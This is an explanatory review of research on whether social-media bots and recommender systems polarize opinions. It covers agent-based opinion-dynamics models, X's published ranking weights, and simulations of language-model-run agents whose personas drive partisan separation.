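Sharing only agreeable posts reduced polarization in this model, probably because nearly all the posts were more moderate than the community that saw them. An agent at +1 with aligned posting publishes posts between 0 and +1, and a follower at +1 who sees a post at 0.8 moves towards it 90% of the time. With conflicting posting, the same follower also sees posts at −0.8 and moves away from them 90% of the time, which keeps it at the extreme. The result therefore depends on the assumption that very distant opinions repel people.

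A topic-following bot fits neither rule, because it reposts anything on its topic regardless of the opinion expressed. It could spread moderate posts that conflicting posters would never share. It also writes nothing new, so it lowers the share of new posts. If 100 repost-only bots joined 900 equally active people who wrote new posts half the time, that share would fall from 50% to 45%. In this model, such a small change would matter mainly near a tipping point.

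Oliveira and colleagues also fitted the model to the sizes of real retweet cascades about Brexit and about vaccines in Italy. Both fitted simulations ended up polarized, although about 66% of posts were new in the best fit for Brexit and about 9% in the one for vaccines, so a shortage of new posts can't fully explain the polarization. According to the preprint, the Brexit data imply that at most about 27% of posts were new, far below the fitted value. The researchers suspect that this dataset was missing some retweets. The corresponding limit for vaccines was about 14%, which is compatible with the fit.

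### One bot and a recommender

In *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated 100 agents who could all see one another's posts, then added one bot with a fixed opinion and no direct links to any of them. The bot's posts could reach the agents only indirectly, through a recommender that chose what each agent saw.

Opinions ran from 0 to 1. The agents' opinions were drawn from a distribution centred on 0.4, and the bot's opinion was 0.8. The probability that an agent engaged with a post equalled the distance between its opinion and the post's. An agent at 0.4 therefore had a 40% chance of engaging with a post at 0.8, but only a 10% chance with a post at 0.5. If the agent engaged, it updated its opinion, and otherwise nothing changed.

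For the first ten steps, agents saw random posts while the recommender collected data. It then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how likely each agent was to engage with a post. The only input was the distance between the agent's expressed opinion and the opinion in the post. The recommender filled each agent's feed with the posts that had the highest estimated likelihood of engagement.

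Pescetelli and colleagues ran each simulation twice from the same random starting point, once with the bot and once without. Across 100 pairs, the bot shifted the agents' mean opinion by about 5%. At any step, only about 2.5 agents engaged with the bot's posts, and their opinions changed by 30% on average. These agents could then pass part of the change on to others.

This is a shift in the average, which is different from polarization. If every agent's opinion rises by 0.02, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.42, but the agents are as far apart as before. The bot could also have shifted the average while pulling the agents closer together.

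The default engagement rule also gave the bot an advantage. Agents preferred posts far from their own view, so the recommender learned to promote distant opinions, and the bot's opinion was fairly distant from the average. In the supplement, the researchers also tested agents who preferred similar posts and agents who preferred either very similar or very different ones. If agents engage mostly with similar views, a recommender is less likely to show them a bot they disagree with, so the bot would mainly reach agents whose opinions are already close to its own.

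The default rule is plausible, though. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied X's feed. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the study found that the feed put engagement first and showed people more of what they hate. But unlike the simulated agents, people who reply angrily to a post may not move towards its view.

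The missing links may have restricted the bot less than it seems. The recommender chose everything the agents saw, and it could recommend the bot's posts like anyone else's. So the bot could influence agents both by appearing in their feeds and by skewing the data the recommender learned from. Pescetelli and colleagues emphasize the second effect, but the comparison with a bot-free network measures both together. They could separate the two effects by letting the recommender learn from the bot's behaviour while keeping the bot's posts out of every feed.

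The results for individual agents are harder to interpret. Pescetelli and colleagues report that nearly every agent ended up with a different opinion when the bot was present. Their paper gives the difference as 33 to 48 percentage points in one passage and 2 to 48 in another, and the bot's opinion as 0.8 in one place and 0.7 elsewhere. Even if runs with and without the bot start identically, the bot's influence may not explain the whole difference, because one small change early in a random simulation can alter many later events. Replacing the bot with an agent of average opinion, instead of removing it, would show how much individual opinions diverge from this effect alone.

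### How X's ranking counts reposts

Real recommenders are much more complicated. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) describes code that X released in January 2026 for its "For You" feed. In this version, a model based on Grok, X's family of language models, ranks posts using each user's engagement history.

An update in August 2026 revealed how much weight X gave to different actions. Social Media Today listed about 1 point for a repost, 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply or a quote, and 20 for copying a post's link. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code, explains that X multiplies these weights by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not by the number of people who have already done so.

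Suppose the system predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of copying its link. With the August weights, these add 0.05, 0.02 and 0.20 points to the post's score. If 1,000 bots have already reposted it, the formula adds no points directly for those reposts. The bots could still raise the score if training on their behaviour leads X's model to predict more engagement with such posts. This would be the kind of influence Pescetelli and colleagues had in mind, but the published weights don't show how large it is or how well X removes bots from its training data.

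The ranking also makes a bot's reposts less likely to reach its own followers. According to JOPR, X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow by 0.75, and applied the same multiplier to reposts from accounts the viewer did follow. Original posts from followed accounts kept their full score. In a follower's feed, a bot's repost therefore needed a raw score a third higher than that of an original post from a followed account to rank equally. The system gathered a few thousand candidate posts and showed about 35, so many reposts presumably never appeared.

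The weights change often. Mick's thread on the early December 2026 release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the weight of a like as 0.708. Mick also found a rule that X had built but not switched on, which would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it had more than seven reposts per 100 likes. The rule would use actual counts, so bots could trigger it. If X switched it on, three bots could push a post with 100 likes and five reposts over the limit by reposting it without liking it, which would make the post less likely to reach strangers.

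## Simulations of bots among people who change their minds

To find out whether bots can push people's opinions apart, researchers simulate people who revise their views after hearing from others, then add bots that never revise theirs. In most of these models, people converge on the bots' view if all the bots are on one side, and stay divided if there are bots on both sides. The exceptions are mostly models where people ignore anyone too different from themselves.

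In these simulations, bots influence people directly, unlike in the previous section's recommender model. Nearly all of these bots push a fixed opinion. A topic-following bot has no opinion of its own, so the results apply to it only indirectly.

### Two rules for changing an opinion

Suppose each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means full support for a new motorway. Under the averaging rule, people replace their opinion at every step with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to:

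*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *x*ⱼ(*t*) is person *j*'s opinion at step *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. Each person's weights, including the one they give themselves, add up to 1. This is the French–Harary–DeGroot model, often shortened to DeGroot. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) explains that if people average equally with their neighbours, they eventually reach consensus.

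Under the bounded-confidence rule, people average only with those whose views are close enough to their own. *The bridges to consensus* (2021) gives the version by Hegselmann and Krause:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 / *N*ᵢ) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*), summed only over people *j* with |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)| ≤ *ε*

Here *ε* is the tolerance, as in the follow-and-unfollow model described earlier, and *N*ᵢ is the number of people whose opinions are within *ε* of person *i*'s, including person *i*. With a tolerance of 0.3 and no bots, four people with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 form two pairs, at 0.15 and 0.85, which never get closer to each other.

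A bot enters either model as a stubborn agent, which influences others but never changes its own view:

*x*_bot(*t* + 1) = *x*_bot(*t*)

### One bot, then two

Ana's opinion is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6. They listen to each other, and both give equal weight to everyone they hear, including themselves. Without bots, both move to 0.5 in one step and stay there.

Now suppose Ben also follows a bot whose opinion is fixed at 1. After one step, Ana is at (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 and Ben is at (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.67. After two steps, they are at 0.58 and 0.72. After 20, both are above 0.98, and they keep moving towards 1. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 towards zero, so polarization falls, as it would have without the bot. The bot changes the opinion they converge on, and it affects Ana through Ben even though she doesn't follow it.

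If Ana instead follows a second bot fixed at 0, she moves to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.33 while Ben moves to 0.67. At the next step, Ana's average is (0.33 + 0.67 + 0)/3, which is again 0.33, and Ben stays at 0.67. They keep talking to each other but never agree. The gap between them has grown from 0.2 to 0.33, so polarization has risen.

The effects of two opposed bots cancel out for the average opinion, which stays at 0.5, but not for Ana or Ben individually. The average stays there only if the bots balance. In a different model, *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) shows that competing bots cancel out only if their influence meets an exact algebraic condition.

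### Fake-news bots and a signal of the truth

*Social Media Networks, Fake News, and Polarization* (Azzimonti and Fernandes, 2018, later revised) puts two opposed bots into a network of 3,991 accounts with 87,134 links. About 600 accounts, or 15%, followed one of the bots, never both. The rest followed neither bot but could still hear from people who did.

Each account also received unbiased signals about the truth, which the researchers set at 0.5. These signals and the account's contacts had equal weight. Each link had a 50% chance of being active at each step.

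Accounts in this model average evidence instead of opinions. Each keeps a count of evidence for a view and a count of evidence against it, and its opinion is the first count divided by the total. People get one new signal per step, but a bot adds 25 pieces of evidence for its own side, which gives it a lot of weight. If a person with counts of 2 for and 8 against (an opinion of 0.2) averages with a bot that has 48 and 2 (0.96), the person ends up with 25 and 5 (0.83), ignoring any new signal. Averaging the two opinions would have given only 0.58.

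To measure polarization, Azzimonti and Fernandes sorted people into seven groups by opinion and calculated

*P* = Σₖ Σₗ *π*ₖ^1.5 *π*ₗ |*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ|

where *π*ₖ is the share of people in group *k* and *y*ₖ is their average opinion. The score is higher when groups are large and far apart. The researchers scaled it so that a population with half its members at 0 and half at 1 scores 1. For any two equal halves, the scaled score is simply the gap between them.

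The simulations covered 1,233 versions of the network, each with a different random choice of bot followers. Long-run polarization averaged 0.08 and never exceeded 0.16. The average corresponds to a mild disagreement, such as between two equal halves whose opinions differ by 0.08. The simulated people began evenly spread over the seven groups, which scores about 0.35 by the formula, so polarization fell even with the bots present. Without influential bots, however, it would have fallen to zero, because everyone would eventually have learned the truth.

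The bots had a much larger effect on the average opinion, which ended anywhere from 0.03 to 0.97. Evenly matched bots kept people's opinions apart, as with Ana and Ben, but a dominant bot pulled most of the network to its side. Azzimonti and Fernandes measured each bot's influence by PageRank, which counts an account's followers and gives more weight to influential ones. When the two bots' average influence rose by one standard deviation, polarization rose by 0.32 standard deviations. When the difference in their influence rose by one standard deviation, polarization fell by 0.75 standard deviations and misinformation, the average squared distance from the truth, rose by 0.87.

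Doubling the bots' audience to 30% of accounts also increased polarization. Ten bots that each added 5 pieces of evidence per step produced about 20% more polarization than two that each added 25. With ten bots, it was harder for any one of them to dominate.

Finally, Azzimonti and Fernandes added a tolerance limit. Median polarization fell as people became less tolerant, even though listening only to the like-minded might be expected to drive people apart. Intolerant people ignored the bots early on and relied more on the unbiased signals, which brought them together around the truth. The researchers warn that this result depends on people's starting views. If many had begun with extreme views, the bots might have been within their tolerance.

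### How much people tolerate

Lu and Lee (2024), in *Agents of Discord*, also placed bots on both sides of a bounded-confidence model and tested several network types. The bots intensified polarization, but only within certain ranges of tolerance. Very low and very high tolerance both slowed polarization.

To see why, suppose Ana and Ben now each follow both bots, one fixed at 0 and the other at 1, and apply the bounded-confidence rule.

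| Tolerance | Whom Ana listens to | Ana ends at | Ben ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Ben and the bot at 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | Ben and both bots | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a tolerance of 0.3, neither bot is close enough to influence Ana or Ben. At 0.7, Ana and Ben both hear both bots, which balance out. Only a tolerance of 0.5 lets each of them hear one bot but not the other.

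Lu (2024), in a master's thesis also called *Agents of Discord*, found that polarization increased with the proportion of bots and with homophily. It was lower when the bots took moderate positions or were at the edge of the network, and when people had less confidence in them. Moderate bots also reduce polarization in the example. If the bots move to 0.2 and 0.8 and the tolerance stays at 0.5, Ana and Ben can hear both of them and agree at 0.5 again.

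Azzimonti and Fernandes found the most polarization when people had no tolerance limit, which seems to contradict the result for very tolerant people. The likely reason is that their bot followers could follow only one bot, so even the most open-minded never received the opposing bot's posts directly. High tolerance protects people from a one-sided bot only if they also hear the other side.

Low tolerance for differing opinions protects people from a bot only if they apply it to the bot. In *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (2026), two stubborn media sources on opposite sides can reach anybody, even people who would ignore another person with the same view as the source. A bot that people mistake for a trusted news source might also reach people who would otherwise ignore it.

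People may also react against views they dislike instead of ignoring them. *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities* (2023) found that adding this repulsion split opinions into more groups than standard bounded confidence did. The model has no bots, but with repulsion, a single extreme bot could attract people near its view and drive others further away.

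### Why a weaker bot might spread further

In *The strength of weak bots*, Keijzer and Mäs (2021) asked how bots could matter when so few people follow them. Their simulation uses Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. People in the model have several separate beliefs instead of one opinion on a scale, and they are more easily persuaded by those who already share some of their beliefs.

The researchers arranged 144 agents in a ring and linked each to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent had three beliefs, each with three possible versions. At each step, one agent sent a neighbour a belief on which the two differed, and the neighbour adopted it with a probability equal to the share of beliefs they had in common. That probability was 2/3 for agents who agreed on two beliefs and zero for agents who agreed on none.

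The researchers then added one bot with fixed beliefs, including one belief that no other agent held at the start. They varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the share of all messages it sent, and counted how many agents ended up with its unique belief.

Bots with more links and more messages converted fewer agents overall. Suppose Carla follows the bot and Dan is her friend. If the bot has changed only one of Carla's three beliefs, she and Dan may still agree on one or both of the others, so she can pass the bot's belief on to him. If it has changed all three, she may have nothing left in common with friends like Dan and so be unable to pass the bot's beliefs on to them.

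Some of the figures make the effect look larger than it is. When the bot sent 15% of all messages, increasing its links from 5% of agents to 95% raised adoption among its direct contacts from 5% to 73% and lowered it among everyone else from 79% to 4%. These percentages only make sense as shares of all 144 agents, since a bot linked to 5% of them has just seven direct contacts. On that reading, total adoption fell from about 84% to 77%, and most of the drop among indirect contacts occurred because hardly any were left. Across all the settings, a simple regression estimates that adoption falls by 19 percentage points as the bot goes from no links to links with everyone, and by 23 as it goes from no activity to constant activity.

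Even the least active of the "weak" bots in this main experiment sent 5% of all messages, over seven times as many as an average agent. Keijzer and Mäs also tested bots that sent only one message in 144 and found the same pattern. The pattern also held on other network shapes, with one-way links, and when agents sent messages to all their contacts at once. The main exception was a bot linked only to the least connected twelfth of agents, which did better when it was more active.

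The study measured adoption, but its results also bear on polarization. When a single bot was very active and well connected, the population could quickly break into groups with nothing in common. So a bot on one side can divide people if they stop influencing each other once they become too different. That can't happen in the averaging model, because people keep influencing each other however different they become.

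### When the bots' opinions differ from people's

Low, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *Carthago Delenda Est*, simulated a debate about wearing masks on a platform like Twitter. Each of 1,000 agents was against, neutral or in favour. In most scenarios, 100 of them were bots that never changed their stance. The others could switch after reading enough posts from another side.

The table gives the number of agents, including bots, with each stance after 28 simulated days, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is the variance of the stances, calculated from these counts with "against" as −1, "neutral" as 0 and "in favour" as +1. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the population is split evenly between the extremes.

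| Scenario | Against | Neutral | In favour | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 139 | 129 | 732 | 0.52 |
| No bots | 12 | 61 | 926 | 0.10 |
| Bots with the same mix of stances as people | 25 | 63 | 912 | 0.15 |
| Bots half against, half in favour | 196 | 8 | 796 | 0.63 |
| Bots all against | 760 | 6 | 234 | 0.72 |
| Four bots against for each one in favour | 540 | 7 | 452 | 0.99 |
| Bots half against, half neutral | 305 | 568 | 127 | 0.40 |

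Without bots, the majority grew until it included nearly everyone. Bots that mirrored people's opinions barely changed this outcome. Low and colleagues conclude that bots can cause polarization if their mix of stances differs from people's.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the bots that mirrored people's opinions also behaved like ordinary users, while the bots in the last four rows mostly wrote replies and were as active as the busiest people. But the researchers also ran simulations in which the bots behaved like ordinary users and were half against and half neutral. These runs ended with 109 agents against, 124 neutral and 767 in favour, so the majority grew much less than with the mirroring bots. The bots' mix of opinions therefore seems to matter even when their level of activity is the same.

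When every bot was against masks, the population ended up more polarized than it began. The bots were backing a small minority, and moving people to it from a large majority increases division at first. The runs may have stopped partway through this shift. With more time, everyone might have turned against masks, and polarization would then have fallen.

Neutral bots had a different effect. When half of the bots were neutral and half against, more than half of all agents ended up neutral, and the variance was lower than at the start. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a related result from a model without bots, in which making a neutral person more stubborn can reduce polarization and disagreement.

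Averaging over 20 runs may also exaggerate the splits. An average of 540 against and 452 in favour could mean that most runs ended in an even split, or that each side won some runs by a wide margin.

### People who keep quiet or change their links

Bots might also change which opinions people are willing to express. In a "spiral of silence", people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking, which makes their side look even smaller. A few bots could start this by making one side look more popular. Stukal and Philippov (2022), in *Promoting a Leader or a Cause?*, note that in earlier simulations of this spiral, bots making up only about 5% to 10% of the network changed the climate of opinion.

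In a spiral of silence, public debate can become one-sided while private opinions remain as divided as before, so a researcher who counted posts would see agreement. Cabrera and colleagues found in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* that more links between communities made a network-wide spiral more likely, while having many small communities helped minority opinions survive.

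Stukal and Philippov's own model lets people change whom they follow. It has two political leaders with opposing views, ordinary users with views between −1 and +1, and bots that share their leader's view. Users can follow accounts whose posts they read and unfollow accounts whose views differ too much from theirs. When a bot follows someone, that person has a 10% chance of following back.

The most capable bots, which could both post and follow people, sometimes reduced how often people retweeted their leader. They helped spread the leader's ideology only if the other leader had no bots. Users' views never change in the model, so it can show how bots affect the circulation of political posts but not whether they polarize opinions.

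As in the follow-and-unfollow model, changing links can divide people without any bots. In *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), agents repeatedly rebuilt their links according to current opinions, and echo chambers formed regardless of the starting network. Even if links are fixed, pairing similar people more often can also divide them. The *Opinion Dynamics* survey describes a model in which this produced separate groups in cases where the original model predicted consensus.

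### Which assumptions matter most

Whether bots raise or lower polarization depends first on what happens without them. In a model where people always reach agreement, bots on both sides can only raise polarization, and a bot on one side can only change the opinion people agree on. The models of Azzimonti and Fernandes and of Low and colleagues both start from nearly this case. If people were already divided into groups that ignored each other, a moderate bot might bring them together. For example, at a tolerance of 0.3, two people with opinions at 0.3 and 0.7 ignore each other. If both follow a bot fixed at 0.5, they move to 0.4 and 0.6 after one step, which is close enough for them to influence each other, and they eventually agree at 0.5.

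Two evenly matched bots divide people when their audiences are separate, but can balance each other out when everybody hears both. Whether their audiences overlap is probably more important than the number of bots, and counting the bots doesn't reveal it.

In a bounded-confidence model, tolerance for differing opinions determines both whether a bot can influence people and whether the people it persuades can still influence their friends. Both are more likely when the bot's opinion is close to the mainstream than when it is extreme, so the most effective bot may not look extreme.

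A bot's position in the network had no consistent effect across these simulations. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's simulations, more central bots increased polarization if they were evenly matched, and reduced it if one was much more central than the other. In Low and colleagues' model, bots that started at the edge of the network, with one link each, hardly slowed the growth of the majority. In Keijzer and Mäs's model, bots with fewer links had an advantage. Agents in that model lost touch with friends who became too different, while the followers in Azzimonti and Fernandes's main model stayed connected and kept passing on what they had heard.

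People can probably separate more easily when they can change their links, but the main studies of bots and opinions mostly leave this out. Azzimonti and Fernandes switched links on and off at random, and Keijzer and Mäs kept them fixed. In Azzimonti and Fernandes's model, followers never leave a bot because they disagree with it. Real followers might, which would make the bot's audience smaller and more like-minded.

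### How much of this comes from data

Azzimonti and Fernandes matched their network to Twitter data fairly closely. Its accounts had 21.8 followers on average, compared with 21.7 in the data, and 29% of links were reciprocal, compared with 32%. Their assumption that 15% of people follow bots has a weaker basis. It comes from a survey in which 15% of people said they were "only a little confident" that they could recognize fake news, which doesn't measure whether they follow bots. The researchers also describe their choices for how people divide their attention and how often links are active as somewhat arbitrary.

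Low and colleagues based their agents' activity on Twitter data and took the starting mix of stances from tweets about masks in March 2020. The distributions of simulated likes, retweets and replies were similar in shape to the real ones. The results depend most on how easily people change their stance, but the researchers had no data on this and chose plausible values. They made 10% of agents bots so that the effects would be easy to see, not as an estimate of the true share.

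Keijzer and Mäs didn't fit their model to data, and they call their effect "a largely untested hypothesis". The hypothesis is consistent with the observation that bots have few human followers while some of their content spreads widely, but so are other explanations. For example, people might spread the same content without the bots' help.

None of these three studies compared simulated changes of opinion with changes in real people. They show that bots could polarize people under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

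### What this means for bots that select by topic

The bots in Azzimonti and Fernandes's model send a fixed message, and so does the bot in Keijzer and Mäs's. Stukal and Philippov's bots can repost something from their feeds, but if they choose nothing, they repost an old tweet from their leader. Low and colleagues come closest to modeling a bot that selects content. Their bots prefer to like or repost tweets that match their stance and themes, as well as popular tweets and tweets by popular authors.

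A theme in this model is an aspect of the debate that has no side, such as comfort or medical authority, so it works somewhat like a topic. In one scenario, the bots kept a rare theme in their posts throughout. One of the 1,000 agents held it at the start and 519 did at the end, compared with 60 in the comparison scenario, where the bots didn't favour it. Since agents could hold only five themes each, it displaced others. This changed what agents talked about, but the numbers against, neutral and in favour did not differ significantly between the two scenarios.

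This is the best support in these simulations for the idea that bots can narrow the range of topics without polarizing opinions. The support is indirect, because the bots also pushed a stance and mostly wrote replies. When Low and colleagues used bots that mainly retweeted, half of them against and half neutral, 740 agents ended up in favour, almost the same as at the start. With bots that mainly replied, only 127 did. In this model, bots that mainly retweet influence opinions much less than bots that mainly reply.

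A topic-following bot could still act as if it had an opinion, depending on what it reposts. Suppose Ben follows a bot that reposts anything about the motorway, and it reposts Ana and Ben equally often. On average it passes on a view of 0.5, so Ben moves to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, the same as without the bot. But if most posts about the motorway come from a campaign group with an opinion of 0.9, the bot acts much like a stubborn agent at 0.9, even though it selects posts only by topic.

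Whether such a bot would polarize people therefore depends on who posts about its topic. Two bots with neutral-sounding topics, such as "road safety" and "wildlife", could repost opposite sides of the motorway debate to separate audiences, the same arrangement that kept Ana and Ben apart. These models can't be used to estimate how common this is, because the researchers chose the bots' opinions directly instead of letting them emerge from a topic.

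## Bots run by language models

When a large language model runs a bot, the operator describes the bot's preferences in ordinary sentences, which the model uses to choose what to repost and whom to follow. The bots on Weibo had a topic label instead, and those in most opinion simulations have a number. In one simulation, 500 agents run by language models split almost completely along party lines. Later runs on a very similar platform showed that a few sentences in the agents' descriptions accounted for much of the split.

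### A preference written as text

A persona is a written description of the character a bot plays. Suppose an operator writes that a bot is a retired nurse who loves cycling and can't stand politicians. Each time the bot visits the platform, the program sends the model this persona and ten posts, with an instruction to choose one post to repost or none. If the model chooses one, the program sends it the author's profile and an instruction to decide whether to follow that account.

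A topic filter for cycling accepts every post about cycling and nothing else. The language model might reject a cycling post because a minister wrote it, and accept a post about hospital staffing. It can also assess the account that wrote a post, which the Weibo bots couldn't do.

The drawback is that nobody sets how much each interest counts. In the earlier models, a researcher chooses the tolerance and can change it from 0.3 to 0.5. The nurse's persona doesn't specify whether cycling matters more than politicians, so the language model relies on patterns from its training data. The persona's layout can also affect how a bot behaves. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, cite an extreme case from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), in which writing personas as prose instead of a bullet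 list changed how often agents cooperated by up to 76 percentage points.

A persona with several interests also has no obvious preferred-topic share, because it's unclear which posts count as matching its interests. This may be one reason most of these studies measure separation by political party instead.

### Five hundred agents on a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small Twitter-like platform for 500 agents run by GPT-4o-mini. They based each agent's persona on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, and had a language model add an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked one agent at random. The agent could write a post about one of ten news headlines or repost something from its feed, and it could also follow other agents.

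The agents mostly followed members of their own party. Over five runs, the E–I index averaged −0.84 (range −0.89 to −0.74), meaning that only about 8% of links among Democrats and Republicans connected agents from different parties.

Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of agents had about 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

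More partisan agents tended to get slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09. Larooij and Törnberg describe this as a "social media prism" that makes extreme voices more prominent. But partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one run the correlation between the two was just 0.01.

The researchers then tried six changes to the platform, each in a more extreme form than a company would likely adopt. The first four affected only posts from accounts the agent didn't follow.

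| Change | Highest follower count | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 203 | – |
| Show the newest posts first | 56 | Much less inequality, no less separation, stronger link between partisanship and reach |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Slightly less separation, weaker link between partisanship and reach, slightly more inequality |
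| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More follows and reposts, little change in structure |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

With newest-first ordering, posts no longer gained exposure by being popular, and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts reduced separation the most, but only to an E–I index of −0.74. One of the five base runs reached the same value without any change, so this improvement could be partly chance.

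### Recommendation in the base model

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization", but their base model included a simple recommender that rewarded engagement. Half of each agent's ten-post feed came from accounts it followed, and the other half consisted of heavily reposted posts from accounts it didn't follow. Elsewhere, they say more accurately that the platform has no complex recommendation algorithm.

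The newest-first condition is a better test because it removed the preference for popular posts, and the agents remained just as separated by party. This supports the weaker claim that separation in this model doesn't depend on ranking by engagement. But the platform still put five posts from unfollowed accounts into every feed. None of the six conditions tested what would happen if agents saw only posts and reposts from accounts they followed.

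The inequality is harder to blame on following and reposting alone, because it fell sharply when the researchers removed the popularity ranking.

### Removing a few partisan sentences

The personas were an even bigger problem for the original conclusion. The survey asks people to rate parties, politicians and organizations from 0 to 100. The persona described the agent as loving any person or group that the respondent rated 90 or more, and hating any rated 10 or less. Before seeing any posts, an agent might therefore read that it was a strong Democrat who loved Joe Biden, hated Donald Trump and had voted for Biden.

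Michailidis and colleagues, who include one of the two original researchers, first removed the lists of loves and hates, then the sentence naming the agent's party, and finally the sentence about its vote. Even after all three cuts, the agents kept their general ideology ("slightly liberal", for example), the issues they considered most important and their personal interests.

In the main runs, 500 agents interacted for 5,000 steps, with ten runs per condition. When agents had full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Removing only the love and hate lists from the personas barely changed the links, but also removing the sentence about party caused the largest shift. As more of the persona was removed, the share of cross-party links approached 21.5%, the figure for a real Twitter network of US state legislators.

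Michailidis and colleagues once describe this as a move towards "almost full integration", which overstates the change if the legislators are the benchmark. When 21.5% of links cross the divide, the E–I index is 0.215 − 0.785 = −0.57, which is still strong separation. State legislators are also unusual Twitter users, and the researchers don't treat the legislators' network as the standard that a simulation of ordinary people should match.

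Each agent also had a public biography of up to 140 characters, which other agents saw before deciding whether to follow that agent. Removing partisan statements from these biographies alone had little effect, and the private instructions mattered far more.

The agents with full personas were already polarized before they had read or reposted anything. When the researchers gave them a questionnaire before the simulation, the difference between their feelings about the two parties was 15 points larger, on a 100-point scale, than it was for the people they were based on. They also attributed almost every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other.

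No version of the personas matched all the real data. Removing the love and hate lists made the agents' feelings about the parties match the survey, but left their links as separated as before. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46% of Democratic agents were willing to follow a Republican, and 22.4% of Republican agents a Democrat. In the follow-back experiment on Twitter, real Democrats and Republicans were about equally selective.

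### What remains of the earlier conclusion

Larooij and Törnberg attributed the separation to the platform's basic design. In their account, agents repost partisan posts, the reposts attract followers, and the new links shape what everyone sees. In the later runs, reposting and following worked as before, but much of the separation disappeared when the personas changed, so the design alone isn't enough to produce near-complete separation.

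The platform's design may still amplify a preference that agents already have. The new runs varied the personas but kept the platform fixed, so they can't show how much the design adds. They also weren't an exact repeat of the 2025 base model, since their main feed favoured posts from the other party. That difference probably doesn't explain the results, which were similar with a newest-first feed and with other language models.

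The six interventions might have larger effects on a real platform than they did in the simulation. An agent whose instructions say that it hates the other party has little reason to follow one of its members, however often their posts appear, but people with milder views might respond more. Larooij and Törnberg instead regarded the effects they found as upper limits on what such changes could achieve on a real platform, because they had implemented them in an extreme form. This problem affects the finding about unequal attention less, because Michailidis and colleagues didn't test whether it depends on partisan personas.

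An exaggerated persona is an error when an agent stands in for a voter, but it can also affect bots on real platforms, where the persona serves as the bot's instructions. An operator who writes "You are a strong Democrat" may get a much more one-sided account than intended.

Another test in the same study used agents that were more like topic-following bots. Michailidis and colleagues told half of the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This didn't reduce political separation. As the political statements disappeared, the agents separated more by their attitude to soccer, but never as much as they had by party. A stated interest can therefore influence whom a language-model agent follows, but how much depends on what else is in the persona. The simulated news may also have given agents few chances to discuss soccer, which could help explain the weaker effect.

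### Recommendation among language-model agents

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, compared two recommendation methods. One added new links to the network before the discussion began, and the other showed each post to a few extra agents without changing any links. The researchers chose the recommended agents either by shared contacts or by a mix of network position and similar opinions.

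In the main simulation, 100 agents discussed remote work for 200 steps. Opinions ranged from −1 to +1, but the language model received them as phrases instead of numbers. Without recommendations, the variance of opinions at the end averaged 0.64, the same as if half the agents were at −0.8 and half at +0.8. Both kinds of recommendation raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. The largest increase came from showing posts to extra agents chosen partly for their similar opinions.

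Some of this increase came from agents receiving more posts. The 200 recommended links, for example, were added to a network of about 250. When the researchers compared runs after agents had received the same number of posts, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. These are small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.15.

The language models also responded in ways that the averaging and bounded-confidence rules don't allow. After reading a more moderate message from their own side, agents became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on the language model. After reading a message from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. Adding one dismissive sentence to a post reduced the average movement of disagreeing readers towards it from 0.23 to 0.06. People may react in similar ways, but the simulation doesn't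 establish that they do so at these rates.

The agents couldn't repost, which is the biggest omission for a study of bots that repost. They also had no memory and accepted every recommended link.

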